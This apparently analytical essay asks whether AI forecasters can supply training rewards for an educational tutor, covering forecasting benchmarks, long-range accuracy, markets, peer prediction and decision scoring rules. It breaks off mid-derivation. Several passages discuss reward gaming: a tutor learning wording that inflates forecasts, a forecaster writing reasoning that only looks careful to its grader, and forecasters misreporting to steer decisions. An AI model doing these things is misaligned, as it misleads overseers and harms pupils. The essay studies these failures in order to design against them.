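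In July, sooner than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. On the market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

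Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the human forecasts in this comparison are old. The superforecasters made them in 2024, on different questions from those the newest systems answered, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

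Metaculus provides fresher comparisons because its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer the same new questions as the bots. A team of Pros beat a team of the best bots in four quarterly tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the Pros led by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points on Metaculus's head-to-head score, and all but the 8.9-point lead were statistically significant. By comparison, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 differ by about 16 points on a similar Metaculus score.

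In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass the Pros by the middle of 2027. The Pros then won another tournament, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

In the spring of 2026, a bot from the company Preseen came third in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that bots took first, second and fifth place in the summer Cup on 5 September. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. But the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

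Markets are harder to beat than most individual forecasters, and an AI system that can see a market's price can copy it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) covers the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

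Chai and colleagues also found a small gap between their system and the human benchmark on 126 Polymarket questions from late August and early September. Their system scored 0.147, better than much larger models, and the human benchmark scored 0.134. If luck varied as much as in the example of 100 forecasters, this gap would be about one standard error.

Some developers have made money by betting against the market. The *Hindustan Times* reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. That would be hard to do by copying market prices, but people who bet similar amounts and lost don't get news coverage.

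This suggests that the best AI forecasters are now roughly as good as excellent human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Training on resolved questions is only part of the reason. Cassi's system, for example, searches for evidence and combines forecasts from several models. *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that training on outcomes has brought small open models close to an earlier generation of commercial ones, but that none of the trained models it reviewed matched the best models available at the time. The closest it cites is Mantic's experimental 120-billion-parameter model, which performed as well as Gemini 3 Pro after such training.

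### What a good forecasting record leaves open

The tutor company would use a forecaster to choose between hints, but a good overall score is weak evidence that the forecaster can do this. Suppose a pupil has a 51% chance of passing with one hint and a 49% chance with another. A forecaster that answers 50% for both has an expected Brier loss only 0.0001 higher than one that gives the correct probabilities. The gap of 0.017 that once separated superforecasters from AI was 170 times as large. A system could therefore rank first on every leaderboard and still be useless for estimating the effect of one hint.

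News questions also resolve the same way whatever the forecaster predicts, and Turtel and colleagues make this independence part of their method. The tutor's forecaster would instead have to predict what would happen if the tutor took a certain action, and its prediction would influence which action the tutor took. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

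These results also don't cover outcomes as distant as the tutor's. The training questions resolved within a day to several weeks, and the Cup lasts four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted in spring 2026 that the resolved questions on ForecastBench were mostly the ones with the shortest horizons. Chandak and colleagues examined forecasts for events up to 2028, but only to see whether they contradicted one another. In their detailed results, training reduced contradictions by 15% on one measure and 4% on another (their main text gives larger figures), but forecasts for an event and its opposite became less consistent.

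The most serious gap concerns text written to raise the forecast. Reporters don't normally choose their words to make an AI forecaster more confident, but a tutor rewarded for high forecasts would learn to. As with the overrated praise in the earlier example, a mistake that affects only 1% of the untrained tutor's hints could affect all of them after training. A leaderboard wouldn't reveal the mistake beforehand, because a forecaster that overrates those hints by 10 percentage points and is otherwise perfect adds only 0.0001 to its average Brier loss.

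Before using the forecaster as a reward, the company could have another model rewrite hints to raise the forecast without changing the mathematics. If the forecasts rose, the forecaster would be responding to wording, and the company could train it to give the rewritten hints the same forecasts as the originals. Wording can also affect learning, so the company would need to test some of the rewritten hints on real pupils too.

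## Checking forecasts of outcomes that are still far off

The tutor company wants a forecaster because the late test results come too slowly to train the tutor, but it needs those same results to train and check the forecaster. If this year's forecasts are too optimistic, the company will find out in two years, which is when it would have found out that the tutor was bad without a forecaster.

Training on resolved questions avoids the wait only where the past resembles the future, and nobody has two-year records of pupils taught by the new tutor. Researchers have proposed several ways around this problem, but each replaces the missing result with an assumption that the company usually couldn't check without late results.

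### Stretching a short-range forecaster

The simplest assumption is that skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones. Alignment researchers have debated this using the example of a model trained to predict one day ahead. One of them expected it to fail at first on events 10 or 100 days away, but to improve greatly after a moderate amount of extra training on longer forecasts. If a training method works for forecasts ranging from one second to one month ahead, the longest is already more than two million times the shortest, and going from one month to two years adds only a factor of 24. The same researcher thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans.

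An opponent replied that a longer task is often a different task. For example, the measures that reduce reported crime over 100 minutes have little to do with those that reduce it over a year. The opponent granted that prediction might be an exception, because it is such a natural concept, but thought this would depend on what the model had to predict.

The earlier tutor example shows why the factor of 24 may be misleading. Pupils who got worked solutions were ahead after one month, level after six and far behind after two years. A forecaster trained on one-month results would favour worked solutions, and extra training on three-month results would seem to confirm that preference. It could predict the two-year result correctly only if it detected that these pupils were forgetting faster.

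The two sides also discussed keeping some feedback out of training. Developers need training feedback for a great many actions, but they could spend perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per case on feedback that only decides whether to use a system. If the company used two-year results only to decide whether to keep its forecaster, training could not directly select for ways to exploit those results. But these checks would be too rare to improve the forecaster much. They also would not test forecasts over longer horizons, and the more optimistic researcher still saw a significant chance that a system would work over one year and fail later.

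### How well people forecast decades ahead

Human forecasters provide some evidence about how fast skill fades. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for track records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded that we can learn very little from them, because most were vague, few came with probabilities, and there was rarely a simple baseline to compare them with. One forecast from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" by 1988, with no definition of "reliable". The tutor's late test avoids this vagueness because it has a date and a pass mark.

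The evidence is better for shorter periods. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an earlier posting of the same review, includes a chart in its notes on the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at picking the right side. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

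The notes also re-examine a well-known claim by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that experts' accuracy declined towards chance five years out. In his data, the share of variation in outcomes that experts' forecasts accounted for fell only slightly, from roughly 16% over one to two years to 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters estimated how likely countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, to have their borders change. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate forecast uses the share of cases in which the event happened, a figure nobody could have known in advance, as the probability for every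 country.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: base-rate forecast | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: base-rate forecast | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Error rises partly because more countries change in 25 years than in five, which makes outcomes harder to guess. Comparing people with the base-rate forecast partly corrects for this. By these rounded scores, nuclear experts' error was about 67% below the base-rate forecast's at ten years and 50% below at 25. On borders, the advantage shrank from about 36% to 12%.

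So some skill lasted for 25 years, and it lasted better on the topic where expertise helped. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a chance. Only 13 forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the nuclear results rest on just three countries that changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The study shows that long-range forecasting is sometimes possible, but the company can't use it to judge whether its own forecaster has the skill.

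### Scoring a forecast against the next one

The company could also score September's forecast for a pupil against October's, which should be better because the forecaster has seen another month of her work. The company then scores October's forecast against November's, and so on, until it scores the last one against the late test.

This works in principle because a correct forecast equals the average of the correct forecasts that may follow it:

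E[Y | today] = E[ E[Y | next month] | today ].

If the score is the squared difference between today's forecast and the next one, the forecaster does best by reporting the value it expects the next forecast to have on average. When the next forecast is correct, that average is also the correct forecast for today.

Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, uses the same idea. After each step, the program moves its old estimate some way towards the new one:

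f(xₜ) ← f(xₜ) + η[f(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ)].

Here η sets the size of the adjustment, and at the last step the real outcome Y replaces f(xₜ₊₁). (The general method also adds any reward received along the way.)

The chain gives feedback after one month instead of 24, and with much less noise. For pupils with about a 50% chance of passing, the pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so the company needs 2,500 pupils to estimate the average result to within about one point. If forecasts typically move by 5 points in a month, it needs only 25 pupils to estimate the average next forecast with the same precision.

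But wrong forecasts can also agree with each other. Suppose the forecaster gives every pupil whom the tutor praises a 70% chance of passing, when the true figure is 50%. If it repeats the 70% each month, comparing each forecast with the next shows no error until those pupils take the late test. Small errors can also add up across successive forecasts. If each of 24 monthly forecasts is on average one percentage point higher than the next, and the last is one point higher than the actual pass rate, the first is 24 points too high.

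The company can fit the later links in the chain to former pupils' records. The chain is then a surrogate index with many links, and each link has to hold for the new tutor's pupils as it did for earlier pupils.

Rewarding a forecaster for agreement between its forecasts also gives it an incentive to ignore new evidence and repeat its first number. The usual form of temporal-difference learning avoids this by treating the later forecast as fixed when it adjusts the earlier one. A company that trained a forecaster on its total score over two years would need a similar safeguard.

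### Markets and the cost of waiting

When traders in a prediction market buy a contract to sell it before it pays out, their profit depends on the next buyer's price instead of the outcome, so an error can last as long as traders expect others to share it. The problem is worse for distant events, because anyone who bets against the error has to tie up money until the event and forgo the interest on it.

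Suppose a contract pays a dollar in 20 years if an event happens, and the market pays no interest on traders' money. If a bank pays 4% interest, even a trader who knows that the event will happen should pay no more than about 46 cents (1/1.04²⁰ dollars) for the contract, because 46 cents in the bank would also grow to about a dollar in 20 years.

The same applies to bets against the event, so prices can stay wrong across a wide range. If the true chance is p, buying the contract earns more on average than a bank deposit only when its price is below 0.46p. Betting against the event costs one dollar minus the price, and earns more on average than the deposit only when that cost is below 0.46(1 − p). If the true chance is 30%, an informed trader who holds to the end has no reason to trade at any price between about 14 and 68 cents.

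Over the tutor's two years, the range is much narrower. If a pupil's true chance is 50%, any price between about 46 and 54 cents can persist. That range is still far too wide for comparing two hints whose effects differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

A market can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money it holds. Traders would still have to wait and bear risk for a small gain, and traders with motives other than profit may move prices.

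Organisers could also avoid the wait by paying out on the market's own final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value, since nothing outside it determines what a contract is worth. The paper also describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, in which the researchers paid out on final prices because the replications took so long. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so this is not evidence that a market works when traders know it will settle on its own prices.

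### Paying forecasters without an answer

Peer prediction methods score each person's report by comparing it with other people's reports. The simplest version rewards agreement, but this gives forecasters a reason to hide what only they know.

Suppose half of all pupils pass, and each of two teachers sees a different piece of evidence about a pupil. Each piece points to the right result 80% of the time. A teacher with encouraging evidence should believe the pupil has an 80% chance of passing. But there is only a 68% chance that the other teacher's evidence is also encouraging, so she expects the other's honest report to average 0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20%, or about 61%. If the teachers are penalized by the squared difference between their reports, she does best by reporting 61%. If the other teacher reasons the same way, her best report falls to 54%, and further rounds of this reasoning bring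 both reports to 50%, where they contain no information about the pupil.

Reciprocal scoring is meant to get forecasters to converge on the truth. It puts them in separate panels and pays each forecaster for predicting the other panel's median. A forecaster who expects the other panel to look hard for the truth has a reason to do so too. But both panels could instead settle on a familiar published figure, and the payments would not reveal that they had.

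Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, reduce the pull towards the average by scoring forecasters against someone better informed. Their market works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds her own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
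3. The last forecast, r, takes the place of the answer.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives S(q, r) − S(q′, r), where q is her forecast, q′ is the one before it, and S(q, r) = r log q + (1 − r) log(1 − q).

The payment is positive if she moved the forecast closer to the last one by this measure. In the teachers' example, suppose the reference forecaster has ten other independent pieces of evidence but doesn't see the first teacher's report. The first teacher's best report under this score is then 78.5%, close to her honest 80%. In the market, the last forecaster does see her report, which tempts her to mislead that forecaster. This is unprofitable if enough independent evidence comes after her report. Too little comes after the last few reports, so those forecasters receive a flat fee.

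Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof needs enough forecasters, and it assumes that they:

- are rational and don't mind risk, and know this about one another;
- start from the same prior beliefs;
- would reach a different belief from each possible piece of evidence;
- have evidence that is independent once the outcome is given.

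The rule also has other equilibria. If everyone reports the same number whatever their evidence, such as the overall pass rate, nobody gains by deviating, because the last forecast will be that number too. Everyone's reward is then zero, because q equals q′, so forecasters have a reason to prefer honest reporting, but the rule can't force them to coordinate on it. Srinivasan and colleagues also say that peer-prediction methods have had limited testing, with mixed results.

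Assuming independent evidence is a serious problem with AI forecasters. Fifty copies of one model may all overrate praise for the same reason. The last copy's forecast would then contain the same mistake, and the market would reward the others for making it.

People may not meet the assumption about prior beliefs either. In theory, rational people with the same prior beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups had four months to discuss their reasons and were given incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views. If an organiser paid specialists for predicting the superforecasters' median, the specialists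 would earn most by reporting a number they thought was too low.

Honesty is also harder to reward in large crowds. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) shows in a model that if everyone's payment depends on a shared record, the advantage of honesty shrinks exponentially as forecasters' information becomes more redundant. In the same model, an honest forecaster keeps a constant advantage if the organiser scores her against a label made without her report.

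### Consistency checks

The company can also look for forecasts that can't all be right. If the forecaster gives a pupil a 60% chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of failing, at least one answer is wrong. The company can see this without waiting for the pupil's result. Likewise, the forecast pass rate for a whole class should equal the average of its pupils' forecast chances of passing.

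Forecasts over different periods should also fit together. If an event has a constant probability f each year, independent of earlier years, its probability over T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A constant 1% yearly risk compounds to 63% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues used this kind of formula to extend people's five-year forecasts to 10 and 25 years, then compared the results with the forecasts those people gave for the longer periods. Most people whose five-year forecasts were 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than the formula implied. The nuclear experts, who were also the more accurate group, came closest to the formula. This suggests that more consistent forecasters are also more accurate, though the formula may be wrong if the risk changes over time.

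For the tutor, comparing the monthly forecasts with each other provides another check. Individual forecasts should rise and fall as news arrives, but the average should not drift in a predictable direction. If forecasts for each new group of pupils start at 62% and fall to 57% by December, either the early ones are too high or the later ones are too low.

These checks can expose a bad forecaster, but a bad forecaster can also pass all of them, for example by adding 10 percentage points to every pupil's chance of passing and taking 10 from her chance of failing. If the company rewarded only consistency, training could produce a forecaster that always gave every pupil a 50% chance of passing.

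### Grading the reasoning

A grader can read how the forecaster reached its answer as soon as it has finished. Chai and colleagues reward their forecaster on such grades partly to avoid rewarding lucky guesses, but also because outcomes often take weeks or months. The model that does the grading follows a rubric and never learns what happened. It marks five things:

- whether the searches looked for information that mattered;
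- whether the forecaster weighed the reliability of its sources;
- whether it separated facts from assumptions and considered other scenarios;
- whether the evidence justified the probability and any changes to it;
- whether its notes recorded the evidence accurately.

The reward is the average mark, from 0 to 1, or −1 for a serious violation such as an invented fact. The forecaster can pause to replace its search results with a summary of its current beliefs, and the grader marks each stretch of work between pauses. The table shows the Brier score after Chai and colleagues added each part of the method.

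| | Polymarket questions | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| With the summary tool | 0.193 | not tested |
| After learning from examples of its use | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| After rubric rewards, first algorithm | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| After rubric rewards, second algorithm | 0.160 | 0.176 |

Most of the improvement on the Polymarket questions came before the rubric rewards, while most of the improvement on ForecastBench came from them. The trained forecaster did better on the Polymarket questions than its grader, which scored 0.174 when it made the forecasts itself. But the rubric did not help in every setting. The first algorithm reduced accuracy on Polymarket from 70% to 65% when used without the summary tool and with one mark for the whole attempt.

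Chai and colleagues also prove that rubric rewards can give the same average training signal as outcome rewards, with less noise. The proof assumes that the rubric is calibrated, meaning that its marks match the outcome rewards on average. A developer can check this next week for questions that resolve by then, but has to wait two years for two-year questions. Calibration on the short-term questions may not carry over, because research habits that are good for forecasting news may be wrong for judging what a pupil will remember.

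A forecaster may also learn to write reasoning that merely looks careful. Della Penna limits how much this can weaken the incentive to report honestly. If a forecaster's own report can shift the probabilities of the grader's possible verdicts by at most ε, and a change of verdict can alter the payment by at most L, then honest reporting loses at most 2Lε of its advantage over dishonest reporting. For example, if L is 1 and honesty would normally earn 0.05 more than the best dishonest report, an ε of 0.03 could reduce that advantage by 0.06, which would remove the incentive. Larger payments would not help, because they increase the advantage and the possible loss in the same proportion.

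### Backtesting on history

Backtesting comes closest to a real long-range test. To test 20-year forecasts, a developer could train a model only on text written before 2000, ask it about 2020, and score its answers immediately. Including later text could give away the answers. But the model would have less to learn from than a current one, so its score might not show how well the current model forecasts.

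Long horizons also leave few separate tests. Ten years of school records contain only five non-overlapping two-year periods, though each may cover thousands of pupils. A century contains five 20-year periods, and one war or new technology can affect the answers to hundreds of questions in the same period.

History may hardly test forecasts of rare events. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the absence of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 doesn't show whether the yearly risk was 5% or almost nothing. With a 5% risk each year, there would still be about a 28% chance of 25 years without a war. On whether a nuclear war would occur within ten years and within 25, the nuclear experts had an average Brier score of 0.01, compared with 0.06 for the others. If a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have averaged 0.85 and the others 0.73, making the experts look worse.

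The tutor's outcome is common enough to avoid this last problem, but all the old pupils were taught in other ways. The company can partly test for this by training the forecaster on some teaching methods and having it predict outcomes for pupils taught by a method it wasn't trained on. If it ranks the unfamiliar method incorrectly against the others, the company has little reason to trust it on the new tutor's hints. Even a correct ranking is only indirect evidence, because none of the old methods was adapted to raise the forecaster's predictions.

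## Paying a forecaster whose forecast decides the action

Proper scoring rules reward honesty as long as a forecaster's report has no effect on the result used to score it. The tutor company would break this condition because it would use the forecasts to choose between hints. It would give the pupil the hint with the better forecast and, two years later, learn only how that hint turned out.

### A lie that nobody can check

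Suppose the company asks an expert to forecast how one pupil would do with each of two hints, uses the hint with the higher forecast, and scores her by her Brier loss on the result. She believes the pupil has a 0.7 chance of passing with hint A and a 0.1 chance with hint B. If she reports this honestly, the company uses A and her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If she reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the company uses B and her expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Lying lowers her expected loss because the company never finds out what would have happened with A. It also cuts the pupil's chance of passing from 0.7 to 0.1.

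Under the Brier loss, an honest forecast p has an expected loss of p(1 − p). This is highest at 50% and falls towards both 0 and 1, so the expert does better when the hint with the more predictable result is used. With two hints, the better one has the lower expected loss only if the two chances of passing add up to more than 1. If a pupil will probably pass with either hint, the expert does best by being honest. But if the chances are 45% and 40%, she gains by understating the 45% so that the other hint is chosen. Pupils who are already struggling would therefore tend to get the worse hint.

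Decision markets have a related problem, because a trader can profit by steering the decision towards the action whose forecast was most wrong. The economist Robin Hanson proposed these markets in 1999. They run one market for each available action and cancel all bets on the actions not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's current forecast is a 2/3 chance that solar makes a profit and a 2/5 chance that wind does. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast, using a version of the Brier score. If she corrects only the solar forecast, wind has the higher forecast and the company chooses it. She earns zero, because she hasn't improved the wind forecast.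 If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and she expects to earn 2/9 for her correction.

### Why every action needs some chance

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule solves this problem if the company always takes the action with the best forecast. Under any scoring rule, an expert who is asked about every action will sometimes do at least as well by misreporting.

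Chen and Kash, with their co-authors, extended the result. They call a payment scheme strictly proper if honest forecasts for all actions earn more, on average, than any other report, whatever the final decision is. They prove that this requires every action to have some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts are. Suppose two experts disagree only about an action that the company will certainly not take. Both expect the same payment from any given report, so the same report is best for both, even though it can't match both of their beliefs.

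A small exception applies when a company has a single expert, whose report alone settles the decision. Some schemes can then rule out an action after certain forecasts, but other, almost identical forecasts must always leave that action some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues doubt that the exception is useful in practice.

### Dividing the score by the probability

Random choice doesn't restore honesty by itself, because the expert could still try to make the predictable action more likely. The company also has to adjust the payments. Let φ(a) be the probability that it takes action a after seeing the forecasts, and let S(p, Y) be a proper score for a forecast p when the result is Y. The company scores only the action it took, and divides that score by φ(a). The expert's expected payment is then

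Σ φ(a) · E[S(pₐ, Y) | a] / φ(a) = Σ E[S(pₐ, Y) | a],

where both sums run over all the actions. The probabilities cancel, so she expects the same total as if the company had tried every action and scored each forecast. She can't gain by changing which action is likely, and honesty is best for each forecast separately.

Suppose the company uses the better-looking hint 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. An honest expert now has an expected loss of 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30. If she reports 0.05 for A, her expected loss rises to about 0.72, even though the company will then nearly always use B.

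Keeping the expert honest lowers the pupil's chance of passing by 0.03, to 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67. The scores on the rare hint are also 20 times as large as usual, so if the company uses B and the pupil passes, the expert's loss is 16.2 instead of 0.81. Using B less often reduces the harm to pupils but makes the scores more erratic. The expert's average loss is 0.30 in every row of this table.

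| Chance of using hint B | Lost success | Multiplier for scores on B | Standard deviation of the expert's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.006 | 100 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.0006 | 1,000 | 8.1 |

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each test. Students will neglect the questions he seldom marks unless he gives every question some chance of being marked and gives more weight to those he marks less often.

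The same correction works for traded contracts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proves that a trader expects the same profit as under the scoring rule if each contract pays 1/φ(a) dollars instead of $1. If the company has a 5% chance of using hint B, a contract on B pays $20 when the company uses B and the pupil passes. To someone who thinks the pupil has a 10% chance of passing with B, the contract is worth 0.05 × 0.1 × $20, or 10 cents, so the company can still read the price as a probability. There is a separate dispute over whether that probability describes what the hint causes. Unlike in Hanson's design, buyers get no refund if the company uses A, so they lose their stake at least 95% of the time.

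The company can set the probabilities after reading the forecasts, provided the experts trust that every action will keep some chance of being chosen. That trust may be hard to earn, because once the company believes that B is bad for pupils, it has a reason to skip the lottery.

Such a lottery would probably do little harm in the tutor's case. Most hints differ far less than A and B, and if two hints differ by one percentage point, using the worse one 5% of the time lowers the average result by a twentieth of a point. The number of possible hints is a bigger obstacle. When a tutor writes its own text, almost every possible hint has a tiny probability, so the multipliers would be enormous. The company could instead randomise between a few kinds of hint, such as worked solutions and guiding questions, and ask for forecasts about those. A lottery is unacceptable when one of the actions could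 do irreversible harm.

### Paying for results

A company that always wants to take the action that looks best can ask an expert to recommend one instead of forecasting the result of each. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that the expert must then be paid something like a share in the result. If she earns a dollar when the pupil passes, she can expect 70 cents from recommending A and only 10 cents from recommending B.

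The company can also learn how good she thinks the recommended hint is by offering shares at rising prices. She will buy every share that costs less than she believes it is worth. In one version, an expert who reports a chance of m receives 2m shares at a total price of m², so her reward is

2mY − m².

This is a one-line form of the adapted Brier score that Chandak and colleagues used to train their forecaster. The expert again does best by reporting honestly, and on average earns the square of the true chance, 0.49 for hint A and 0.01 for hint B. The expert therefore does best by recommending A and reporting 0.7.

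Similarly, Chandak and colleagues' model produced both an answer and the probability that it was right. With an ordinary Brier loss, it could have scored perfectly by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and assigning it a probability of zero.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a recommendation scheme can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended action, not about the rest of the outcome forecast. Suppose the best action could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while a worse one always leads to the same bad outcome. A standard Brier score, with higher scores being better, gives an honest expert 0.1 on average for the first and 1 for the second, so an expert paid by that score is tempted to recommend the worse action. Any extra payment for describing the spread of outcomes correctly creates some temptation like this. The restriction matters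 little to the tutor company, because for a pass-or-fail test the expected value is the probability of passing. But the company learns nothing reliable about the hints that the expert rejects.

Whether the scheme works also depends on what the company wants. Chen and colleagues show that it works for anyone who maximises an average, such as the pass rate. It fails for a decision maker who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take either for certain.

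Oesterheld and Conitzer find that the single-expert scheme also works with several experts after a few changes, as long as the company stops them from selling shares they don't own. An expert who sold such shares would profit if the project went badly, and so would gain from giving bad advice.

Paying for results gives the expert a stake in the recorded outcome, so she can gain from faults in how the company measures it, such as a late test that always uses one format. Her payment also has to wait for the test, so the scheme doesn't shorten the two-year delay.

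### Experts with a stake of their own

So far we have assumed that the expert cares only about her score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers experts who also gain or lose from the decision. In the paper's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

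Suppose the mayor will move the ceremony indoors if the forecast chance of rain is above 40%, and the forecaster believes it is 30%. Reporting 41% adds 0.11², or about 0.012, to his expected Brier loss, so he gains by lying if he receives a kickback worth more than that.

Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which sets the payment so that it and the forecaster's private benefit add up to a proper score. Here, the mayor could deduct the value of the kickback from the forecaster's payment whenever she moves the ceremony indoors. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold beforehand, as long as he can see afterwards which decision she took.

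The mayor has to know how large the kickback is. If she doesn't know exactly, Boutilier derives limits on how far the forecaster will misreport and how much the decision will suffer. With the Brier score, an uncompensated benefit of 0.01 can move the report by at most 10 percentage points, because misreporting by 0.1 lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.1², or 0.01. Multiplying the score by 100 would reduce the limit to one percentage point. Larger payments can therefore outweigh a private stake, as Della Penna proves more generally.

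The mayor's case is also easier than the tutor company's, because her choice of venue doesn't affect the weather and she can always check the forecast. The tutor company can't check a forecast about a hint it didn't use, so it would need to combine compensation with one of the other remedies.

### Scoring against something observable

The company could avoid the problem of the missing result by scoring forecasts against something it will observe whichever hint it uses. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose this for a decision maker who has some private evidence of her own. For the tutor, the evidence might be a senior teacher's verdict on one of the hints, which the company keeps secret. The method would work as follows:

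1. For each hint, the forecasters take turns to give the chance that the teacher's verdict is favourable. Each sees the earlier forecasts.
2. After the last forecast, the company reveals the verdict and pays each forecaster for improving on the one before.
3. The company combines the verdict with the final forecasts and uses the best hint.

The payments don't depend on which hint the company uses, so the company never has to use one that looks worse. As long as the forecasters don't know which hint the teacher has judged, they have a reason to be honest about both hints.

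The company still has to convert forecasts of the verdict into forecasts of the late test. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation, a signal is favourable two-thirds of the time for a good action and one-third of the time for a bad one. At those rates, a pupil whose chance of passing is P has a 1/3 + P/3 chance of a favourable verdict. A 70% chance of passing becomes a 57% chance of a favourable verdict, and a 10% chance becomes 37%. Converting a verdict forecast back into a test forecast multiplies any error in it by three.

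If the company has no evidence of its own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest getting it from an adviser who receives a share of the profits, which again means waiting for results. They also suggest asking two people for their evidence and paying them by peer prediction, which compares their answers over many similar tasks so that they gain nothing by giving the same answer every time. They recommend this method partly because outcomes may take a long time to arrive.

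Scoring by proxy is the only one of these remedies that also removes the two-year wait for payment, but the company has to trust the proxy. Like Srinivasan and colleagues' market, the method assumes independent evidence, so it would reward the forecasters for any mistake they share with the teacher. The company also has to know how verdicts relate to late results. The decision maker in the simulation learned this by trying actions and seeing how they turned out, which would take the tutor company years.

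### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that decides an action can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a school puts pupils into a faster maths set if their forecast chance of passing is above 50%. In an extreme case, 90% of pupils pass in the faster set and 10% in the slower one, regardless of which pupils are in each. For any pupil, a forecast of either 0.9 or 0.1 would then be accurate. Both have an expected Brier loss of 0.09, so the scoring rule gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the forecast that helps the pupil.

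Each of these forecasts is a fixed point, meaning it equals the true probability once people have reacted to it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. They studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its earlier predictions have shaped.

A forecaster with a proper score may not even report a fixed point. Suppose a pupil's confidence depends on her forecast, p, so that her true chance of passing is

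q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

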